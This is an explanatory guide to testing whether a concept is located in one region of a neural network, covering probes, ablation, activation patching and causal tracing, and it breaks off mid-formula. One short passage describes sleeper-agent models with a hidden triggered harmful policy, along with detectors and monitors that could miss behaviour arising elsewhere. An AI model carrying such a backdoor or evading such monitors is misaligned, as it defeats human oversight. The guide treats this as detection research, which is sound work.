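# How to test whether a concept is located in one place in a neural network

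## What it means to say that a concept is in one place

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Looking at the weights does not reveal what any part of the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal computations. Many of their results are claims about location, for example that certain neurons store a fact or that a few components encode whether an answer is true. Other people rely on these claims to monitor a model for danger, remove a capability from it or change a fact it has learned.

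"The concept is here" can mean several things, and researchers often describe evidence for one meaning in words that suit another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

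In these tests, a concept is a variable that a person can define independently of the network, such as where the cheese is in a maze or whether a text is about biology. A concept is goal-relevant if its value helps determine what outcome the system acts to bring about. Some researchers use the word "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units that humans have no name for. Tests of location use the narrower definition because the tester must be able to vary the concept deliberately.

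### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the previous layer as its input.

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to what is already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding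 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting list of numbers. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution and see what changes. The sum also lets information persist from layer to layer, so the same concept may turn up in many places.

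A region is any specified part of the network: a layer, a head, a set of neurons, a set of weights, or a direction. Sometimes one neuron responds to one concept, activating strongly whenever the text mentions "blue" and hardly at all otherwise. More often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. A concept may then correspond to a fixed pattern across many neurons, which is a direction φ in the space of possible activations. Multiplying φ and the activations h term by term and adding the results (the product φ·h) gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, which remains unproven for large language models, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly.

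Whether a concept is "in one place" depends partly on what counts as a place. A concept that lies along a single direction of the residual stream may involve every coordinate of the stream, so it is in one place if places are directions but spread out if they are neurons. Finding one such direction also doesn't show that the concept is represented nowhere else. For example, researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by changing its activations along a single direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may exist that nobody has identified.

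### Five claims about a region

In an analogy with a restaurant kitchen, the concept is which dish is today's special, the behaviour is what the cooks make, and the proposed region is a chalkboard by the door.

A concept is readable from part of a network if an outside observer can work out its value from the activations there. A concept can be readable from a part even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information, because the activations can carry it as a by-product of other computation.

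A kitchen's order board is sufficient to control what the cooks make if changing "fish" to "lamb" on it makes them produce lamb. The board can be sufficient without being necessary. If someone wipes it clean, the cooks can ask the head chef and still make fish.

A component is necessary for a concept if removing the component stops the behavior that depends on the concept. Components that the network needs for every task also pass this test, even if nobody could read the concept from their activations and no change to those activations would make the network act on a different concept.

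The board is exclusive if nothing else carries the concept in a form that the cooks use or could quickly start using. Suppose wiping the board ruins tonight's service, but by tomorrow the cooks find a copy of the week's menu in an office drawer. Then the board was necessary but not exclusive.

Finally, the board is specific if it affects the cooking through this concept and not through something correlated with it. Suppose it shows only the day of the week, and the cooks know that Friday means fish. An outsider can still read the special from the board, and replacing "Friday" with "Tuesday" still changes the dish. But that replacement also changes the staff rota, and if the fishmonger fails to deliver one Friday, the board still shows "Friday" even though the special isn't fish.

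Not all writers use these words the same way. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance with the region ablated (its activity replaced by an uninformative value) to performance with the network intact, which corresponds to wiping the board. Their sufficiency score is the fraction of the behaviour that remains when everything *outside* the region gets uninformative values, which is a different test from changing "fish" to "lamb". A chalkboard would score zero because it can't make dinner without cooks, even though rewriting it changes what the whole kitchen does. Their specificity score divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. It would reveal the changed rota only if the rota were among the controls, and it would miss a correlate that affected none of them.

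### What a probe shows

Readability is the easiest of the five to test. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a region's activations h and predicts the concept as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g turns the linear output into a prediction. The tester fits W and b on labelled examples without changing the network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input's language. The tester feeds that layer's activations to a probe and checks whether the probe can tell English from French.

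A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present and easy to extract. The ease is the informative part, because the input already contains all the information in a form that is hard to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that an image classifier's later layers can never contain more information about the input than the earlier ones, although linear probes do better on the later layers.

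A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. That information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may have picked up something correlated with the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which probes reliably recovered a linguistic property that the models could not use to perform their task. Elazar and colleagues removed a property and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's performance does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

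A flexible probe may also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. The standard check is a control task, which means training the same probe on random labels. In one comparison by Voita and Titov, the probe scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, so accuracy barely distinguished them. The length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which also reflects how much effort the extraction takes, was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may take a form that the probe cannot extract.

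A concept may not be located only in a particular group of neurons, even if it can be read from them and switching them off has some effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that a handful of neurons signal when a language model is making up an answer. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 348,160 MLP neurons, a probe restricted to nine of them separated made-up from correct trivia answers well (an AUROC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Switching off the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, only about one percentage point less. Across three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons also correlated above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection, and probes built to select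 few neurons tend to pick an arbitrary member of each correlated group. These correlations do not prove that the network uses the other neurons, but without further tests it is hard to believe that it uses only the selected ones.

### What each use requires

Readability is often enough for someone who only wants a warning, because a detector can work without anyone knowing whether the signal it detects causes anything. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to follow a harmful hidden policy. A linear detector built from generic prompts, which included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

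Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set a stricter standard. They argue that monitoring a model's truthfulness by examining a few attention heads requires showing that the location is unique or at least necessary, because changes in unrelated parts of the network can alter the behaviour without any sign in those heads. The two positions are compatible because they concern different levels of reliability. A monitor that usually detects the behaviour needs a readable region and test data that resemble deployment, while guaranteeing that it never misses the behaviour also requires that the concept be located only in that region.

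Deletion is the more demanding case. To rid a model of dangerous biology knowledge by removing a region, the region must be necessary, or removing it changes nothing. It must also be exclusive, or the ability survives elsewhere or soon comes back, and specific, or the model loses chemistry knowledge too. Gradient routing, a training method in which chosen data can update only chosen parts of the network, is an attempt to create such a region in advance.

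Rewriting a concept, by contrast, requires the region to be sufficient and specific. For example, suppose we want to send an agent to a different corner of a maze by editing its representation of the cheese's location. A second copy of that representation elsewhere doesn't matter as long as the edited region overrides it. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks by how finely a method must separate concepts. Sorting inputs into two classes requires only that a linear boundary can still separate them. Steering may need only the block of dimensions shared by a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating its individual element.

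"This is the best place to edit" is a sixth claim, and it does not follow from the other five. Editing a component that has never held the concept could still change the model's behaviour, and might do so more effectively than editing the component that holds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit alone does not show whether success grows with the strength of the localisation, whether editing that component was necessary for the change, or whether editing another component would have worked better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also distinguishes claims about control from claims about mechanism. Only claims about mechanism concern the computation that the unmodified model performs.

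### What to fix before the test

Suppose someone claims that forty neurons in one MLP block encode whether a text is about biology. Before running any experiments, the tester should write down five things.

The first entry specifies the region and its size, including which forty neurons the claim covers and whether it covers them at every token or only the last. Size matters because changing a large enough region will affect almost anything the network does. To control for this, the same test should be run on many random sets of forty neurons from the same block. Matching on size alone may be too lenient. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that some components matter for producing fluent text of any kind, and that a control that ignores this general importance can by itself make a concept appear localised when the signal is weak.

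The test next needs data in which the concept varies separately from properties that usually accompany it. Texts about biology contain more Latin names than other texts and read more like textbooks, so the dataset should include casual writing about biology and textbook passages about other subjects. If two properties always change together in the data, no analysis can determine which of them the region represents.

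The specification then names the behaviour to measure and the unrelated behaviour that should stay the same. For edited facts, Hase and colleagues score whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, whether it also does so for paraphrases, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. For example, after an edit that makes the model place Paris in another country, it should still place Marseille in France. The choice of measure is an assumption. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists it among those that researchers commonly leave unstated, along with the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway.

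Last is the result that would refute the claim, with a number attached. For the forty neurons it might look like this.

| Claim | Refuting result |
|---|---|
| Readable | The stated probe does no better on new texts than chance or a control task would explain |
| Sufficient | Giving the neurons their "biology" values during another text leaves the output as it was |
| Necessary | Biology performance survives their removal |
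| Exclusive | Biology performance survives, or returns after brief retraining |
| Specific | The effect follows textbook style when style and subject come apart |

Random sets of forty do just as well, which also counts against location, whichever row is in question. Wang and Veitch say they see no useful sense of localisation that is consistent with a place being no better than a random one.

All this means much less if the tester picks the region using the same results they report. Alpaca-7B, the model that Wang and Veitch studied, has 1,024 attention heads. Even if none of them were related to truthfulness, about 51 would pass a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate, and the best of them would look impressive. The selected neurons can also change from run to run when the signal is real. When Cavus and colleagues repeated their procedure on resampled training data, the average overlap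 between the selected sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set.

The simplest protection is to choose the region on one set of examples and test it on a separate set. Statistical corrections can also limit errors in choosing the region. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) searches five layers at a significance level of 0.005 each, which caps the chance of any false selection at 0.025. But interpretability researchers rarely work in a single pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that they watch results come in, adjust their evaluation sets and look for counterexamples. It offers error bounds that stay valid under such adaptive evaluation, provided the claim stays the same. A tester who changes the region, the behaviour or the threshold is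 making a new claim, which needs new data.

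## Removing a region and measuring what is lost

Ablation, which replaces a region's activity with an uninformative value, tests whether the network needs that region. For the forty neurons that supposedly encode whether a text is about biology, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact network on a set of biology questions and on several sets of unrelated questions, and record each score.
2. Run the same questions again, overwriting the forty activations with the replacement value at every token the claim covers. Everything downstream computes as usual from the altered activations.
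3. Subtract the second scores from the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random sets of forty neurons from the same block.

Setting the neurons' outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as replacing their activations with zero, and it is permanent.

### What to put in the region's place

The layers after the region still expect an input from it, so the tester has to supply something. Four choices are common.

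| Replacement | What it removes | What damage it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | All information about the input, plus the region's average contribution | Often large, because many regions are never near zero in normal use |
| Mean over many inputs | Differences between inputs | Usually less, though the average may be a value that no real input produces |
| The region's value on another, randomly chosen input | Information about this input | Inserts information about the other input, and the result varies from draw to draw |
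| A learned constant | Differences between inputs | The least that any constant can add |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from removing a region into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used, and only this part of the damage is evidence about the region's role. Spoofing is the harm done by the value inserted in the region's place, which can make the network treat the input as a different input or leave it with a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training.

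Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the region's output with a learned constant. It starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average. Since the constant carries no information about the input, any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a resampled value instead must come from spoofing.

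Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task common in this research. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, inserting the learned constant did 11.1% as much damage as inserting zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a resampled value. Most of the damage the usual methods measured for a typical component therefore came from the inserted value. A large drop under zero ablation is worth checking with a learned constant before drawing a conclusion, although this also requires a separate optimisation for every random comparison set.

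The texts that supply the replacement values have to include subjects other than biology. If the tester averages the forty activations over biology texts only, the neurons keep their "biology" value, and the ablation removes almost nothing that the claim is about. Resampling from other biology texts has the same flaw, and so does a constant learned on biology questions alone.

Even a well-chosen average can be a poor replacement for a particular input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a, then replacing the activation with v administers a "dose" of

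λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. For example, if the neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 4 for the false one, the midpoint is 5, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. Zeroing is meant to remove the signal, but here it pushes the neuron five times as far from the midpoint towards "false" as the false statement does. Setting the neuron to its mean activation gives a dose close to 0 when averaged over many pairs, but the dose can be far from 0 on any one pair, especially if the neuron responds almost identically to both statements.

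Zero ablation can also magnify the components it leaves in place. Before producing its output, a transformer normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of its size. If removing a component shrinks the stream, everything left is divided by a smaller number. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how often the stream shrank when they ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It shrank on all of those tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resampling. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the score of the correct next token even though the head had been helping to predict it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed at its original value.

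### Measuring selectivity

A fall in the biology score means little without knowing what else fell. Scores on different question sets first need a common scale, such as the share of above-chance performance that the ablation destroys:

D = (intact score − ablated score) / (intact score − chance score)

The selectivity of a region R for biology is then

S(R) = D_biology(R) − the largest D(R) on any unrelated set.

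Subtracting the largest unrelated loss, rather than the average, keeps several unharmed abilities from hiding one that is badly damaged. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses the same difference but replaces D with the drop in the correct answer's log-probability.

The tester also computes S for each of N random regions. If k of them are at least as selective as the candidate, then (k + 1)/(N + 1) estimates how often a random region would be at least that selective.

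The numbers in this example are invented. The tester ablates the forty neurons. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy on average.

| Questions | Intact | Ablated | Loss (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 85% | 55% | 50% |
| Law | 75% | 53% | 44% |
| Chemistry | 80% | 58% | 40% |

The model has lost half of its biology ability. The tester also ablates 200 random sets of forty neurons, and none of these ablations causes a loss of more than 12% on biology, so the original forty neurons clearly matter to the model. But there is little evidence that they matter to biology in particular. Their selectivity is only 50 − 44 = 6 percentage points, and 18 of the random sets reach 6 or more, which gives 19/201, or about 9.5%. The similar losses on law suggest that the forty neurons may help with something all the questions share, such as picking one of four lettered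 options.

Random sets can be matched on more than size. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder control for a set of three attention heads. From 5,000 random sets of three, it kept the 16 closest to the original set in damage to the task, overall change in the model's output and depth in the network. For the forty neurons, the equivalent would be random sets whose removal harms the model's performance on ordinary text about as much as removing the candidates does. Removing a biology region should also harm performance on biology more than removing those sets does.

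### Regions that many tasks need

A region that tracks word order, marks the end of the question or keeps the answer in the requested format will look necessary for any subject the tester chooses.

Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of question (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and facts). For each model and kind of question, Quirke zeroed attention heads one at a time, ranked them by selectivity and assembled a set of five. Of the 18 sets, 13 were cleanly selective, two also did wider damage and three failed. One of the failures was the arithmetic set in Mistral, which lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.951 and that of answers in another category by 0.953. Zeroing just one of its heads, in the first layer, lowered the arithmetic log-probability by 0.877, but that head had a selectivity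 of only 0.001. Judged by raw damage, it would look about ten times as important to arithmetic as any other head in the set. Each category contained only 25 questions, so the 13 clean results also need to be confirmed on new questions.

A set can look selective on one measure but not on another. Five heads in Qwen looked selective for arithmetic by log-probability, with a loss of 0.364 on arithmetic and at most 0.051 elsewhere. But when Quirke checked the model's written answers, the ablation had spoiled 9.2% of the answers to 120 arithmetic questions and 10.0% in the worst-hit comparison category, mostly questions about clock times. Quirke also ablated the leading head and restored its normal activity at only some tokens. Restoring it while the model read the question repaired 2% of the damage, and restoring it at the answer repaired all of it, so the head seems to support whatever answer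 the model is about to give. Varying the answer format is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake. If the forty neurons encode biology, removing them should also hurt the model's free-text answers.

If removing the region causes a selective loss that is larger than the loss from removing well-matched random regions, the tester can say that the region is necessary for this behaviour on this kind of data. This does not establish specificity, because the neurons may respond to a correlate of the concept, such as Latin names, that is absent from the unrelated questions. It does not establish exclusivity either, because ablation tests the network only with its present weights. The network could contain a second copy of the concept that later layers currently ignore. That copy would not change the result, even if brief retraining could put it to use.

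### When removal does little damage

If the biology score instead barely changes, the forty neurons are not necessary, but the intact network may still use them.

The simplest reason that removing a region can have no effect is redundancy. Suppose a network treats a text as biology when its total evidence exceeds 2, and two regions each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves 3, so the decision stays the same, but removing both changes it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in a simplified additive network, whose parts do not adjust when one is removed, every one of several redundant parts can look dispensable in this way even though copying activity into any of them from another run would flip the decision. The two tests can disagree because ablation measures a part's contribution on one input, while copying measures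 the difference between its contributions on two inputs.

In real networks, later components often change when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing the sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads, the "name movers", do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues measured a margin of 2.57 between the scores of the right and wrong names in the intact model. Removing all three heads lowered it only to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

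In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the amount that score falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it recomputes. They ablated a layer by substituting its activity from 15 other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while later MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered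 it less.

At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation. The model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which researchers had earlier suggested as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backups.

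Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted better without the head. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, the damage from removal was not clearly related to that effect. A tester therefore cannot correct every ablation result by the same factor. Rushing and Nanda still expect ablation to separate important components from unimportant ones, with mistakes near the borderline, because repair is usually incomplete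 and a few components matter far more than the rest.

### Whether self-repair means a second copy

If repair happens because another part of the network carries the same concept and takes over, the concept was never exclusive to the ablated region. Other kinds of repair involve no second copy, so repair alone doesn't show that the concept was also located elsewhere.

Normalisation can partly offset the effect of an ablation. Ablation shrinks the residual stream, and dividing by its size then magnifies what is left, so the correct answer recovers some of its score. Rushing and Nanda estimated, using a measure they treat as rough, that this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found "erasure" neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head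 also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's job.

This kind of opposition is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer in these models therefore measures what remains of its contribution after the correction, which may be much less than the layer originally added.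 GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in GPT-2, so it may be a poor guide to the other models.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is opposition that was there all along. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. They then varied the dose given to those neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

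E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons and γ is the strength of the coupling. For 68 of the 81 directions the slope γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the direction contributed more to the verdict as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

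This is good evidence about one task, in which the model judges a short factual statement with a single word, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. The researchers chose the 81 directions because these directions promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, and others might behave differently. They report that seven of the ten name-related heads they could test in GPT-2 small follow the same law. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that model as dormant, but their measurements also fit a graded response, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation and responded more as more name movers were ablated.

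The two accounts are also partly compatible. A head that writes the right name more strongly when the name movers are gone is a second place where the network can produce the name, whether it switches on or responds in proportion, but a neuron whose negative contribution only shrinks towards zero is not such a place. So the tester should check the sign of the later component's contribution after the ablation, as well as how much it has changed.

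### Searching for backups

A tester who suspects a hidden backup could ablate the region together with every other part of the network in turn, and compare the joint damage with the separate damage. Gong and colleagues turn this into a ranking. They ablate each candidate once with the original region present and once with it already removed, and score the candidate by the growth in its effect:

growth = effect with the region removed − effect with the region present.

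A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A completely dormant backup can also be provably indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the tester measures each one separately in the intact network, so telling them apart requires some form of joint removal.

On GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing the 16 matched random sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage of that size in general. After the name movers were removed, freezing the known backups at their original outputs to keep them from responding reduced the model's margin by another 0.57.

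The method has worked less well outside that textbook case. Across twelve further tests, the rank correlation between a head's growth score and the amount of repair it performed was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads the method selected always completed a known mechanism better than random heads, but they beat the next most obvious candidates in only five. The method is a reasonable way to choose which heads to examine for backup behavior, but failing to find a backup with it is weak evidence that none exists.

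If removing the forty neurons causes only a small loss on biology, a second test is needed. With the forty removed, the tester ranks the other neurons by growth, then uses fresh questions to measure the loss from ablating the top-ranked neurons and the original forty together. If this joint loss far exceeds the sum of the losses from ablating each group separately, the forty neurons share a role with the others that the first test missed. The combined set should be compared with random sets of its own size.

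## Copying activity from one run into another

Ablation removes everything a region contributes, so performance may drop because of the loss of any information the region carried. Activation patching changes only the information that differs between two inputs. The tester chooses inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on both, copies the region's activations from one run into the other, and lets the later layers compute from the result.

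Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations represent several facts about the prompt, including that it is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that a location should come next. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model represents the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt tests where it represents the language. Copying between prompts that end with "in the city of" and "in the country of" tests where it represents which property of the landmark to look up.

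To test the forty neurons that supposedly encode whether a text is about biology, the tester could use two textbook passages, one on biology and one on geology, matched in length and format. The tester would run the model on the biology passage, record the neurons' values, and copy them into a run on the geology passage. If the model then continues the geology passage as though it were about biology, the neurons are sufficient in the sense defined at the start.

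### Restoring an answer and spoiling it

Researchers call one prompt of the pair "clean" and the other "corrupted". In denoising, the tester patches clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for regions that restore the clean answer. In noising, the tester patches corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for regions that spoil the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain it, so a region can pass one test and fail the other.

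In an invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word stops the circuit from producing "Prize". Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still receives a random word instead of "Peace". Denoising the neuron does restore it, even though everything before the neuron remains corrupted.

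Copying a neuron's clean activation into another run can restore the answer because that activation already contains the result of earlier steps. A region that restores the answer may therefore only be passing on what other regions computed. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer restores the clean output exactly on every task, but this doesn't show where any concept is located.

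Noising also tests necessity less directly than ablation, because it replaces the region's value with one from another input instead of removing that value. If activations from the Louvre prompt stop the model from answering "Rome", the region may have held the model's only copy of the landmark, or the false information may have outweighed a correct copy elsewhere. It helps to record which answer replaces "Rome". "Paris" means the copied activations set the landmark to a new value, whereas an unrelated word may only mean that the patch disrupted the computation.

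Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the region, so it doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through a later head. Path patching instead lets the change reach only one chosen later component. To test whether a proposed set of components is all that the behaviour needs, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything *outside* the set, on prompts that vary every part of the task, and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

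### Causal tracing

The best-known use of patching to locate facts is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It restores clean activations into a run whose input the tester has corrupted with noise. For one of their prompts the procedure is:

1. Clean run. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the tester records its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
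2. Noised run. The tester adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial lists of numbers) of the tokens that make up "Space Needle". The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. Restored run. The tester adds the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one chosen token and layer. Everything later computes from this mixture.

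To test MLP layers, the tester often restores several neighbouring layers together and slides this window through the network.

Meng and colleagues measure the effect as the rise in probability from the noised run to the restored run. Dividing that rise by the damage the noise did gives a fraction that is easier to compare across prompts:

fraction restored = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

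If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run, 0.001 in the noised run, and 0.5 in the noised run with a region restored, the fraction is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.54.

A score of 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the fact is in the region, because one region's score doesn't limit what another region could restore by itself. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so the next layer might also score 0.54, and the scores of all the layers can add up to much more than 1.

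Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of that drop. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring activity in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is expected because any model must compute its answer there.

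As a control for information that merely passes through, they also restored a state in the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. They therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. The control is good evidence that those blocks do something important to the subject's representation on these prompts, but weaker evidence that the facts are stored only there. Hase and colleagues found that tracing scores do not predict where an edit will succeed.

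### Why patching and ablation disagree

Consider a network with two units, a and b, that both equal a concept c. The concept is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The network's output should equal c, and it could combine the units in either of these ways:

| Output | Restore a in the corrupted run | Set a to 0 in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | Output rises to 1: everything restored | Output stays at 1: nothing lost |
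| max(0, a + b − 1) | Output stays at 0: nothing restored | Output falls to 0: everything lost |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. Parallel components such as backup heads can behave like an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier one can behave like an AND gate.

The concept is in the same places in both networks, and only the last step differs. With the first formula, a tester who uses only patching would conclude that c is in a after patching a, or just as confidently that it is in b after patching b. A tester who uses only ablation would conclude that neither unit matters. With the second formula, the tester who patches would conclude that neither unit matters, and the tester who ablates would conclude that c is in whichever unit they ablated.

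Unit a is not the only unit that holds c in either network. Ablating a in the second network destroys the behaviour, but b still holds a complete copy of c, and changing the constant from −1 to 0 would let the output follow b alone. Brief retraining could easily make that change. Patching or ablating the units together as well as separately shows that they share a role, since restoring both gives an output of 1 in either network.

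In this example, setting a to 0 is the same as giving it its corrupted value, so ablation and noising agree and only denoising differs. The theorem by Khemais mentioned earlier covers another kind of disagreement, which can arise even when the parts of a network don't interact. In his model, the network's internal state is a sum,

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ,

where each part i adds a fixed direction vᵢ in an amount αᵢ(x) that depends on the input, and F₀ is everything else. A linear function turns F(x) into a score whose sign is the network's decision. Let βᵢ be the amount by which one unit of part i raises the score. If inputs A and B lead to opposite decisions, then

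patching part i from A into B changes B's score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)),

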